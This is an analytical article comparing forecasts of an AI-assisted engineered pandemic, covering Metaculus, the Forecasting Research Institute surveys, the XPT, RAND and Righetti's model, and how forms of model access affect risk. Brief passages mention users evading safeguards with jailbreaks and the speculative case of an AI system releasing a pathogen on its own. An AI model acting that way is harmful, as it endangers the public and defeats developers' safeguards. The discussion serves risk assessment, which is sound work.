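# The probability of a deliberately engineered pandemic after general-purpose AI, and how access to models changes it

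## What is being estimated

An engineered pandemic is one caused by a pathogen that people modified or built, whether they released it deliberately or let it escape. Biosecurity specialists discussed the possibility long before recent progress in AI. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made the discussion more urgent because they can explain laboratory biology to anyone who asks, which might allow more people to attempt to engineer a pandemic. Several groups have since estimated the probability, with figures from about 0.1% to 10%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how the questions were worded rather than from disagreement about biology.

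Counting past cases does not help much. Williams notes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that there has never been even a suspected case of a bioweapon killing 100,000 people. The article's forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Its participants were 89 superforecasters (generalists with a documented record of accurate forecasts) and 80 experts, 14 of them specialists in biological risk.

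Later work dealt more directly with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question to 77 people in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Righetti (2025) built a numerical model of attacks by lone actors in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. Two open forecasting sites also host relevant questions. Metaculus has *By five years after AGI, will an engineered pandemic* (2024), and the RAND Forecasting Initiative has *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a future system with roughly human breadth of ability.

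| Source | What has to happen | Release | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Human-caused epidemic, more than 100,000 deaths | Accidental or deliberate | The year 2028 | 0.3% (median expert) |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | Accidental or deliberate | The year 2028 | 0.3% (median of all, first round) |
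| Righetti | Virus made by one to five people, more than 10,000 deaths within three years | Deliberate only | Any one year | 0.15% (author's baseline) |
| Metaculus | Engineered pandemic, one billion infections | Title does not specify | Until five years after AGI | 5% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Engineered organism causes a major outbreak in people, animals or plants | Accidental or deliberate | Before 2030 | 7% (late 2025) |
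| Williams | Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity within five years | Not specified | By 2100 | 4% (superforecasters), 10.25% (biorisk experts) |

### Where the pathogen came from and how it got out

Governments usually sort outbreaks by cause. In testimony to the US Senate, Koblentz (2024) notes that the American biodefence strategies of 2018 and 2022 recognise natural, accidental and deliberate causes. These categories don't specify whether anyone altered the pathogen. A terrorist can spread an unmodified natural pathogen, and a modified one can leak from a laboratory by accident. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants on a scenario in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and starts a global pandemic.

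The same outbreak can therefore count under one question but not another. If someone caused an outbreak by deliberately releasing a pathogen collected in the wild, Parry and colleagues would count it as a human-caused epidemic, because they include every accidental or deliberate release. The RAND Forecasting Initiative would not count it, because it excludes organisms that already exist in their current form outside a laboratory. The Shenk scenario would count for both but would fall outside Righetti's model.

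In the XPT, a single "pandemic risk" figure that combined engineered and unengineered pathogens would be nearly double the risk from engineered ones alone. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance to an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity and 3.63% to an unengineered one. The biorisk experts gave 10.25% and 8.14%.

The RAND question also requires proof, either two declarations from recognised sources or a credible admission by the party responsible, so a forecaster has to allow for an engineered outbreak whose origin investigators never establish. The XPT's organisers instead planned to ask a panel how likely it was that a given outbreak began with a laboratory escape, and to count a 30% answer as 0.3 of an event. Williams therefore reports "expected numbers of events" for escapes and for bioweapons use, which are not probabilities and can exceed one. For example, the biorisk experts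 expected 3.4 uses of bioweapons with at least 1,000 deaths by 2050.

### How large an event counts

Superforecasters in the XPT expected one attack by non-state actors with at least 1,000 deaths by 2050, and 0.038 attacks with at least 100,000 deaths. Raising the death threshold a hundredfold cut the forecast by a factor of about 26. Similarly, Metaculus' *Will synthetic biological weapons infect 100 people by 2030?* (2019) stood at 25%, while the Metaculus question about one billion infections stood at 3%. The deadlines and the forecasters differ, so the comparison is loose, but it is unsurprising that the smaller event has the higher forecast.

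Experts and superforecasters also disagree more about deadlier pandemics. In the XPT, the experts' estimate for an engineered pathogen that kills over 1% of humanity was about two and a half times the superforecasters'. For one that kills 10%, the median was 3% among experts and 0.8% among superforecasters. For extinction, the medians were 1% and 0.01%. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey on the last two events, so their medians are fragile.

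Infection counts differ from death counts because they don't measure severity. A mild engineered virus could infect a billion people and kill few of them. A lethal one could kill 100,000 people but cause far fewer than a billion infections if health authorities contained it early. COVID-19 caused roughly one billion infections in its first year. Pablo (2020), in *How many infections of COVID-19 will be estimated to have occurred*, asked Metaculus forecasters for the total before 2021, and the question resolved at about 1.22 billion.

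Writers on catastrophic risk also use a threshold of one million deaths. Righetti thinks a lone actor's epidemic, once it has taken off, could plausibly kill 100,000 to 10 million people, so a threshold of one million would exclude some of the epidemics that a threshold of 100,000 includes.

The table's figures are hard to compare by eye. Righetti's 0.15% is half the Forecasting Research Institute's 0.3%, but the two estimates define the event differently. His covers only deliberate acts by tiny groups, which lowers the probability, but it counts events with as few as 10,000 deaths, which raises it. The published numbers alone do not show which difference has the larger effect.

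### One year, or up to a date

An annual probability and a probability up to a deadline need a conversion before anyone can compare them. Call the chance in one year p. The chance that a year passes without the event is 1 − p. If the years are independent and p stays the same, the chance that n years all pass without it is (1 − p)^n, and so the chance of at least one event is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

At the median expert's baseline of 0.3% a year, this comes to about 1.5% over five years. At 1.5% a year, the same survey's figure if AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, it comes to about 7.3%. Multiplying the annual rate by the number of years gives almost the same answers over five years (1.5% and 7.5%) but overstates the probability over much longer periods. Several XPT teams started from a historical rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year for pandemics that kill more than 1% of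 humanity and arrived at 20–24% by 2100, whereas multiplying by 78 years would have given 23–27%.

The formula can also be inverted to convert a cumulative probability P over n years into an annual probability, p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* showed a crowd consensus of 7% when its question had about four years left, or 1.8% a year. That is six times the Forecasting Research Institute's baseline. RAND's question also counts animal and plant disease, which may explain much of the gap, but the two estimates also come from different forecasters.

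Both assumptions behind the formula are doubtful here. The two surveys asked only about 2028, and if models improve every year, there is little reason to expect the same p in 2032. If the probability differs from year to year, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Uncertainty about p also matters, at least over decades. Suppose a forecaster thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be zero or 3%, which averages 1.5%. Over five years, the chance of an event is 7.1%, close to the 7.3% the formula gives using the average. Over 75 years, the chance is about 45%, while the formula gives 68%, because there is a 50% chance that the risk is zero and the event never happens.

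The Metaculus question cannot be converted because its window closes five years after AGI, so the window's length depends on when AGI arrives. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2028 is answering about a much shorter period than one who expects it in 2045.

### Two meanings of "general-purpose AI"

Some authors use "general-purpose AI" for systems that already exist. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, an online essay, applies the term to large language models and distinguishes them from biological design tools, which are specialised programs trained on biological data. In that sense the world is already "after" general-purpose AI, and the interesting comparison is between today's risk and the risk had these models not existed. In other sources, including the Metaculus question and the exercises by Shenk and colleagues, the term means AGI. "After" then refers to a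 time that may be years away, when much about science and public health could also have changed.

Evidence about one kind of AI system may not apply to another. *The AI Risk Spectrum (2025)* says that language models mainly lower barriers of knowledge. In its best-known example of misuse, however, researchers took a model built for drug discovery, rewarded it for toxicity, and had some 40,000 potentially toxic molecules within six hours. This is very weak evidence about whether a chatbot makes a pandemic more likely, because the model was a narrow chemistry tool and toxic molecules do not spread from person to person.

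### From intent to epidemic

Every estimate of a deliberate attack assumes the same chain. Somebody has to want to cause an epidemic. That person needs the technical ability, or has to gain it, and then has to prepare and carry out the attack without anyone stopping it. After that the pathogen still has to spread widely enough to count. (Accidents need no hostile intent, so surveys of human-caused epidemics cover a route that this chain leaves out.)

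*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds (2026)* expresses risk as the number of attempts in a year, times the chance that an attempt completes every stage, times the harm from a success. The chance of completing every stage is the product of one probability per stage, each conditional on success at all earlier stages. The probabilities are conditional because people who get through the early stages are probably more capable than the average beginner, so using the average beginner's odds for the later stages would make the product too small.

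Suppose an attempt must pass four stages, each with a 10% chance of success. One attempt in 10,000 would then succeed. If AI doubles the chance of passing one stage, the overall chance doubles, and if it does so at two stages, the overall chance quadruples. AI can add almost nothing at a stage that people already pass nine times in ten. If a stage has two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance of passing it is 19%. An analyst who models only one route therefore understates the risk, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also warns.

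Righetti uses six factors:

- the number of people with the education and money to try;
- the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory;
- the share of those who would also succeed outside one, with controls to pass and police to avoid;
- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that a release grows into an epidemic;
- the deaths if it does.

Multiplying the first five factors gives the expected number of epidemics a year, which is nearly equal to the annual probability when the number is small. The sixth converts that number into expected deaths. Other projects estimate only one factor. For instance, the RAND Forecasting Initiative has a series of questions meant to estimate how many people in the world, excluding those who work for states, have the capability to cause a pandemic. Estimating a probability from that number would also require a rate of intent.

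AI could act at several of these links. The most obvious is information, because a model can find, combine and explain published knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks (2026)* tested this with people without specialist training, who worked on computer-based biology tasks for up to 13 hours. Access to models raised their performance on one test about fourfold, though they often did worse than the models did alone.

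Laboratory coaching is different because much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice and written instructions do not fully convey. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology (2026)* examined such coaching in a real laboratory and cautions that its results on separate skills do not show whether a participant could set up a laboratory or finish a whole project. Righetti also considers operational planning, which affects the chance of getting caught, and the discovery or design of dangerous pathogens, which affects the chance that a release spreads. The experts he interviewed described layers of imperfect defence rather than a single technical step that blocks every attempt, so he studies what happens when AI weakens more than one layer.

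Intent is the link where AI's role is least clear. Righetti sets no capability threshold for it, though he allows that AI could make bioterrorism more salient. His AI scenario also assumes a higher rate of attempts among people without a doctorate in laboratory biology. A language model helps less with physical obstacles than with gaps in knowledge, but automated laboratories might change that by letting software direct manual work. As of October 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a bioweapons project by itself, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen, so the chain still begins with a person.

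### Forms of access

How much this matters depends on who can use the model. Developers who publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, let anyone download it, run it privately and alter it, including by training it not to refuse requests. They cannot recall the copies afterwards. A developer can instead keep the weights and offer the model as a public service, with safeguards that refuse or block dangerous requests, and it can watch for misuse and close accounts. Users may still get past the safeguards with jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests to evade them. Under vetted access, the developer checks who users are and what they need before giving them the most sensitive functions. This keeps help available to working biologists but causes delays and some wrong decisions about whom to trust. Each arrangement gives a different share of Righetti's potential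 actors access to the same capability. Experiments on uplift often do not account for these differences. For example, the laboratory trial behind the survey by Parry and colleagues used some models with their biosecurity safeguards removed, so it measured what the models could contribute rather than what an ordinary customer would have obtained. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about access, but it combined closed weights with protection against jailbreaks in one measure, and its published medians do not separate their effects.

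## The Metaculus forecast for the five years after AGI

On the forecasting site Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability for a future event, and the site combines the entries into a community prediction. In July 2024 it opened the question "By five years after AGI, will an engineered pandemic have infected one billion people?" In December 2024 the community prediction was 10%, with a displayed range of 3% to 11% and 32 forecasters. During 2025 it fell to 5%, with a range of 1% to 10% and 54 forecasters. In October and November 2025 Metaculus also showed 3%, with the same number of forecasters.

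The fall from 10% to 5% may have had little to do with biology. Twenty-two people joined the first 32 between the two predictions, and if they were more sceptical, the prediction would have dropped even if nobody changed their mind. All of these figures predate the AI models of 2026.

The wording doesn't limit how the pathogen gets out, so at face value an accidental escape would count as well as an attack. It also covers the years before AGI, because a pandemic in 2027 would "have infected" a billion people by any later date. Counting the infections would take time. Metaculus took until January 2022 to resolve Pablo's question about COVID-19 infections before 2021.

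The question is one of 33 in Metaculus' series *Five Years After AGI* (2024), and forecasters are to assume that AGI does not cause human extinction unless a question indicates otherwise. This removes some of the worst outcomes, possibly including some engineered pandemics. The effect is small if the Metaculus crowd is right about extinction. On will_aldred's separate question, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024), 142 forecasters put the chance at 2%. Even if every one of those extinctions came through an engineered pandemic, the total chance of such a pandemic would only rise from 5% to about 6.9% (0.98 × 5% + 2%). But *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, which announced the series, puts the chance of doom at around 60%. For someone with that view, the assumption excludes more than half of all futures, and the 5% covers only the rest.

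### When the five years would start

Metaculus has two long-running questions about when AGI will arrive. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces the stricter test, for the "first general AI system". Among other requirements, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it as a machine, be able to assemble a complicated model car given suitable robotic hardware, and average at least 90% on a large set of questions from many fields. The other question, about a "weakly general" system, has an easier test. The title of the pandemic question does not specify either test.

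AI could become dangerous in biology before or after either date. An AI system could give excellent advice on virology years before any system can build a model car, and much of the added risk would then come before AGI by the stricter test. The Metaculus question would still count that risk, but the 5% is not an estimate of the risk caused by AGI.

The question is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2036, which implies AGI at the start of 2031. In March 2026, the median forecast for the first general AI system was September 2032, while Longterm Wiki gives April 2028 for the first weakly general one. By July 2026, the forecasts on Metaculus' list of AGI questions had moved to October 2032 and August 2028. Five years later would be October 2037 for the general system, which has the stricter test, or August 2033 for the weakly general one. The scheduled date is therefore either almost two years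 too early or more than two years too late.

With the formula for converting cumulative probabilities, 5% can imply quite different annual rates. If forecasters spread the risk evenly from the question's opening to January 2036, a period of 11.4 years, the rate is

1 − 0.95^(1/11.4) ≈ 0.45% a year.

If all of the risk falls in the five years after AGI, it is

1 − 0.95^(1/5) ≈ 1.0% a year.

At 3%, the same two calculations give 0.27% and 0.6%. Those forecasters knew that the first year had passed without an engineered pandemic, and counting from mid-2025 to reflect this raises the 0.45% to about 0.5%.

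The date of AGI is a smaller source of uncertainty than how much the risk is concentrated after AGI. Spreading 5% evenly until August 2033 gives 0.56% a year, and spreading it until October 2037 gives 0.39%. How concentrated the risk is after AGI can't be inferred from a single community prediction.

These rates look a little high beside the Forecasting Research Institute's baseline of 0.3% a year for a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths. A virus that infected a billion people would kill more than 100,000 unless it killed fewer than one in 10,000 of them. Almost any pandemic that counted for Metaculus would also count for the Institute, so the Metaculus probability for the same year should be lower. The two groups may just disagree, or the Metaculus forecasters may expect the risk to grow by the 2030s, which would fit with the Institute's experts giving 1.5% if AI reached certain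 capabilities.

### What became of earlier forecasts

Nobody will know for years whether 5% was reasonable, but the periods covered by some older forecasts of biological attacks have ended. In late 2004 and early 2005 Senator Richard Lugar, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in non-proliferation and national security, and 85 replied. Lugar (2005) cautioned in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* that the survey was not a scientific poll. He chose experts whose opinions he valued, including several dozen abroad, and left out serving members of the administration.

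Two questions concerned "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities", one within five years and the other within ten. The median answers were 10% and 20%, or about 2% a year in both cases. The averages were higher, at 19.7% and 32.6%, because some respondents gave very high probabilities, including at least one of 100% over ten years.

*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reviewed the survey almost two decades later and found that none of the nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attacks it had asked about had taken place since 2005. The respondent who was certain was wrong, but the median is harder to judge. A decade without an attack was 80% likely if the true ten-year chance of one was 20%, and 98% likely if it was 2%. The outcome therefore favours 2% over 20% by a factor of about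 1.2, which is very weak evidence.

Taking all four kinds of attack together gives a somewhat better test. Lugar thought the answers implied a combined risk of up to 70% over ten years, which would have left a 30% chance of no attack. A forecast of 10% would have left a 90% chance. No attack occurred, so the evidence favours the lower forecast by a factor of three. That is enough to suspect that the panel was too pessimistic overall, but not enough to show how much it overestimated the biological risk in particular.

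Booker and colleagues also found problems with how the survey produced its numbers. Most respondents answered every question, although few people can be expert in nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons at once. Their tests point to an unusually large number of answers between 50% and 59%, which often happens when people say "fifty-fifty" to mean they don't know. Most documents that cited the survey up to mid-2023 repeated its results uncritically and left out Lugar's caution.

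A US commission made a stronger prediction in 2008. According to The Register (2008), it thought a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction was more likely than not by the end of 2013 unless the world acted urgently, and that terrorists were more likely to obtain a biological weapon than a nuclear one. The review by Booker and colleagues covers those years and reports no attack of the kinds in Lugar's survey. But the commission's members could reply that governments did act, so nobody can score the prediction without first deciding how much action would have been enough.

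This record is a reason to distrust high estimates from security specialists. It is less relevant to the Metaculus forecast, which is several times lower per year and concerns a far larger event. An attack with dozens of deaths might have satisfied Lugar's wording.

### Other forecasts of engineered disease

The XPT's median forecast for an engineered pathogen killing over 1% of humanity by 2100 was 4% among superforecasters and 10.25% among biorisk experts. If the risk is spread over the 78 years to 2100, those forecasts imply annual rates of about 0.05% and 0.14%. The XPT's severity threshold explains part of the difference from Metaculus. One percent of humanity is about 80 million people, so a virus that infected a billion would have to kill 8% of them to count. Timing also matters, because the tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most people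 had not yet seen what a language model could explain.

The biorisk experts' answers are hard to reconcile. According to Williams, their median forecast was zero bioweapon attacks with at least 100,000 deaths by 2050, from states and non-state actors alike. Yet they gave about a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill 80 million people by 2100. Accidents and the later date could explain some of the difference. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimate to particular routes, or may have had in mind a route the tournament left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen itself. The superforecasters' answers were more consistent. They expected 0.15 such attacks by states and 0.038 by non-state actors, a ratio of about four to one.

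The group of experts was also unusual. Eight of the 14 were graduate students, and the organisers had recruited partly through groups that study existential risk. When a reader raised this, the organisers said in a reply published with Williams that they would expect these experts to be more worried about catastrophe than people at a global health security conference.

Both the XPT and the RAND Forecasting Initiative recorded forecasters' reasoning, which is in some ways more useful than the median forecasts. Many XPT participants doubted that anyone would want a weapon that spreads out of control when bullets and bombs are easier to aim. Others replied that this would not stop a group that wants to kill everyone, and that a state without nuclear weapons might value such a weapon as a deterrent. Most teams expected technology to increase the number of people able to make a dangerous pathogen,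 but they disagreed about how hard it would be to make one both lethal and contagious.

A forecaster on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site reached a similar view of attacks and considered deliberate use the least likely scenario. The forecaster thought that a lone terrorist was the most likely person to try, but would almost inevitably fail. An accidental release from a research laboratory seemed to them a much greater danger. They also noticed that the rule for plant disease required only that someone announce a new outbreak, which might include crop problems indirectly caused by bioengineering.

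That matters for interpreting the RAND Forecasting Initiative's consensus of 7%, because the question counts animal and plant disease as well as pandemics. The initiative opened the question in February 2025 and excluded anything investigators might conclude about COVID-19. If other forecasters reasoned in the same way, most of the 7% comes from accidents and crop disease, and the probability of a deliberate pandemic could be well under 1%. Individual answers also varied a lot. In late 2025, one forecaster on the initiative's site gave 5% and another gave 50%.

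The largest panel dealt with AI risks in general. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and see one another's anonymous reasons between rounds. The experts rated 24 risks over the next five years, dividing their probability for each among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic outcomes included those causing more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in damage.

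As Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported, the panel gave AI-enabled weapons and mass harm a 12% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies take practical steps to reduce the risk, and more than 20% if they don't. The category also includes cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, so neither figure is the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic. A cyberattack that did $100 billion in damage and killed nobody would count. Saeri and colleagues put a separate category, "dangerous capabilities", at 21.5% without new mitigation. They acknowledge that AI help with a bioweapon could belong in both categories, so adding the two figures would count some events twice.

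Another reason to doubt that the panel's numbers are literal probabilities is that the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe within five years, even with mitigation. If the risks were independent, the chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030 would be at least 71%, but they aren't independent and the categories overlap, so the implied chance is lower. The question format may have raised the figures for catastrophe, because people who have to divide 100% among five options tend to put something in each. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

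| Panel | Event | Cumulative estimate | Approximate annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar, 2005 | Major biological terrorist attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| Williams, superforecasters, 2022 | Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity by 2100 | 4% | 0.05% |
| Williams, biorisk experts, 2022 | Same event | 10.25% | 0.14% |
| Metaculus, 2025 | Engineered pandemic infects one billion people by five years after AGI | 5% | 0.45–1.0% |
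| RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2025 | Bioengineering causes a major human, animal or plant outbreak before 2030 | 7% | 1.8% |
| Saeri and colleagues, with mitigation, 2025 | Catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks within five years | 12% | 2.5% |

Panels that considered more broadly defined or milder events gave higher annual rates, and the lowest rates were for the deadliest pandemic. This pattern is reasonable and suggests that forecasters paid attention to the wording. It doesn't show that any of the rates is right, since the pattern would be the same if every panel were too high or too low by the same factor.

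### Forecasting an event with no past cases

Forecasters can at least base estimates for natural pandemics on the number of past ones. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, found four in the past 100 years that killed more than about a million people, adjusted for population. At four per century, the chance of another within ten years is 1 − (1 − 4/100)^10, or 33.5%. Samotsvety then considered reasons to lower this estimate, such as better treatments, and reasons to raise it, such as public resistance to restrictions after COVID-19. These adjustments are open to dispute.

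The historical count of bioweapon attacks that killed 100,000 people is zero. Most XPT forecasters also took the historical rate as zero, although some wanted to include attempts, or cases where someone would have used a weapon if they could have got one. A count of zero still sets a loose upper limit on the risk. If 80 years have passed without such an attack, a constant annual risk much above 3.7% is hard to believe, because a 3.7% risk would produce a run that long only one time in 20. Every rate in the table is below this limit, so a forecaster can't use the past 80 years to choose between 0.05% and 2%. Those years would also be a poor guide to the 2030s if AI has made attacks easier.

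With so little evidence to base them on, estimates can differ enormously. Williams lists six estimates of the probability of extinction or near-extinction from biological causes, mostly by about 2100. They range from 0.01% to 3.3%, a factor of 330. Their definitions and dates differ slightly, but not nearly enough to explain the gap.

The outcome of the Metaculus question will barely help in judging how accurate the forecasts were. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If no pandemic occurs, a forecaster at 5% scores 0.0025 and one at 1% scores 0.0001. On an ordinary question where the event does happen, moving from 60% to 70% improves the score by 0.07, about 30 times the difference between those two scores. It would take 59 independent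 questions with forecasts of 5%, all resolved as "no", to conclude with the conventional 95% confidence that the forecasts were too high.

Forecasters have little incentive to think hard about this question. Someone who enters a number today will wait until the 2030s to find out whether it was right, and under most outcomes a careful estimate will score hardly better than a casual one. The pandemic question has 54 forecasters, compared with about 1,800 for Metaculus' question on the date of the first general AI system. A small crowd can be accurate if its members are good and well informed, but readers can't tell whether they are from the community prediction alone. *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus* acknowledges that forecasters have less of a track record over such long periods, and recommends looking at their reasoning before giving their predictions much weight.

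The superforecasters' record comes mostly from questions that resolve soon. Williams considers it an open question whether their skill extends to forecasts for the end of the century, and doesn't say which of the two XPT groups deserves more trust. Their record is still some reason to prefer their lower estimate. But the evidence most relevant to AI-assisted attacks has appeared since 2022, so generalists who answered before then could not have considered it.

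The 5% is still a rough indication that a few dozen amateur and professional forecasters consider an engineered pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 unlikely but far from negligible. It is too imprecise for a decision that depends on whether the risk is 1% or 10%. It also can't show how much any policy would change the risk, because forecasters had to include their own guesses about future policy in a single number. Williams raises the same problem with the XPT and suggests asking for separate estimates under different policies, and also asking shorter-term questions, such as how many DNA companies will screen their orders.

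## The 2025 survey of biologists and forecasters

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for its paper *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. It asked them for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change if language models reached certain capabilities or if companies and governments took certain precautions.

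Such an epidemic could also start with an accident or involve a natural pathogen, so someone who gives it a 0.3% chance must give a chance of 0.3% or less to one that starts with the deliberate release of an engineered pathogen. The second figure could be far lower if they worry mainly about laboratory leaks.

### Who answered

The experts came from the faculty of top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (a network of researchers who design biological systems), major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and biosecurity think tanks. Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab research, 11 in biosecurity only and 8 in wet-lab research only. Nearly four in five had a doctorate. The most common fields of study were biology (46%) and medicine (26%). The Institute chose its superforecasters for their results in geopolitical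 forecasting tournaments.

This panel was larger and better qualified than the 14 biorisk experts in the XPT, eight of whom were graduate students, but it was still a tiny part of the field. The Institute invited about 1,500 experts and told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. About 3% completed the survey. One critic concluded that the results should not change anyone's view much, because so few people responded and the topic may be a fringe concern among biologists.

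The criticism applies more to the 0.3% baseline than to the comparisons between scenarios. People who spend a day or two thinking about AI and bioweapons probably find the subject more worrying than people who ignore the invitation, and the Institute recruited some of them through workshops on the subject. That would push every forecast up. But a person whose baseline is too high can still judge correctly whether a capability would double the risk or multiply it by ten. The comparisons may also be biased, since people who attend such workshops may be more inclined to believe that AI matters.

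The Institute sorted its experts by their knowledge of biosecurity and wet-lab biology, although half of what it asked them was about AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop about methods for estimating AI risk, describes this gap in expertise as a general problem, since few people know both AI development and the area where the harm would occur. Experts of any kind are also scarce, and surveys like this one are expensive. The workshop's participants noted that some well-calibrated generalists can compete with specialists on certain estimates. They left open whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a given AI capability helps with one step of an attack. Their example was a cyberattack, but the Institute's superforecasters faced much the same task in biology.

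Human experts are scarce, expensive and rarely competent in both fields, so the participants also discussed replacing or supplementing them with language models that simulate experts. They found it promising that the models' risk estimates in recent work correlated highly with those of human experts or with known results. But a model that closely imitated the Institute's panel would also have repeated the panel's mistakes about AI.

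### The forecasts

The median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if a language model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. The Institute asked about twelve other capability scenarios, including strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats, and several of them raised the median by a similar amount. Superforecasters gave similar estimates to the experts, whereas in the XPT the two groups differed a lot about the deadliest pandemics.

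The Institute also asked the experts to assume that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus. Their median forecast was 1.25% in the 50% scenario. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed a set of precautions.

| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 1 |
| AI matches a top team on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | 5 |
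| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% | 4.2 |
| The same, with restrictions on models and mandatory synthesis screening | 0.4% | 1.3 |

These probabilities are all small. Even if half of non-experts could make a living influenza virus, the median expert thought there was a 98.75% chance of getting through 2028 without a human-caused epidemic of this size. The experts must therefore have thought that something besides a shortage of skilled people helps prevent one.

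The experts' median forecast was lower for a world in which half of all laypeople can make a living virus (1.25%) than for one in which a model does well on a written test (1.5%), even though the first sounds much more dangerous. They may have reasoned that a model with a top team's knowledge would help with many viruses, and would help trained people too, while the other scenario concerned a single virus and people without training. Or they may not have been very sensitive to the details and added about one percentage point for any alarming advance, which would fit with the similar increases for several other capabilities. The difference could easily be chance in a panel of 46, but two equal forecasts would be almost as surprising.

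The 0.3% is also not a forecast for a world without capable AI. It is the respondents' overall forecast, so it already includes some chance that models would acquire the capabilities. The scenarios assumed that they did so by the first quarter of 2026. Call the probability of a model matching the top team by then q, and the risk if none does r. A consistent forecaster's answers have to satisfy

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r.

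If q is 10%, r is about 0.17%, and matching the team multiplies the risk by nine instead of five. If q is 5%, r is about 0.24%, and the risk rises about sixfold. q can't be above 20%, because r would then be negative. A group's medians don't have to fit this equation as one person's answers do, but the equation shows that the fivefold increase probably understates how much difference the respondents thought the capability would make.

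### What the virology test measures

Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives test results for a language model called Beam, the questions test potentially dual-use knowledge, which could serve research or harm, but leave out explicitly hazardous material. The report treats the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from beginning to end.

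Troubleshooting makes sense to test because it is about as close as a written question can get to tacit knowledge. But even if a model answers such questions well, a novice still has to notice that something is wrong, describe it accurately enough for the model to diagnose, and make the correction by hand.

The questions are also very hard. Of the 279 in the version used for Beam, 172 require images, and Beam answered only the other 107, on which human experts scored 21.1%. A model can therefore beat most virologists while getting most of the questions wrong. Its rank against humans shows that it can answer questions few people can, but not how reliable its advice is. If a project ran into five problems of this difficulty and a model diagnosed each one correctly 40% of the time, it would get all five right at the first attempt in only about 1% of projects. The true figure would be higher,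 because users can ask again and try several remedies, and most problems are probably easier than the ones in the test.

In the survey, the Institute asked when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists, which is a higher bar than the average expert. Team members can cover for one another's gaps, and the best of five teams is harder to beat than a typical one. If team scores followed a normal distribution, the best of five would on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. With so few teams, though, the bar depends quite heavily on who took part.

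According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers first found that respondents linked a model matching top-performing virologists to a large increase in risk. They then ran a study with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, to see how current models compared, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level as of April 2025. This order makes it unlikely that the researchers chose a threshold they knew a model had already passed.

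Most respondents had not expected this until after 2030, and they thought most of the other capabilities would arrive between 2030 and 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks models had probably also achieved the strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats. It concludes that experts were underestimating what current models could do.

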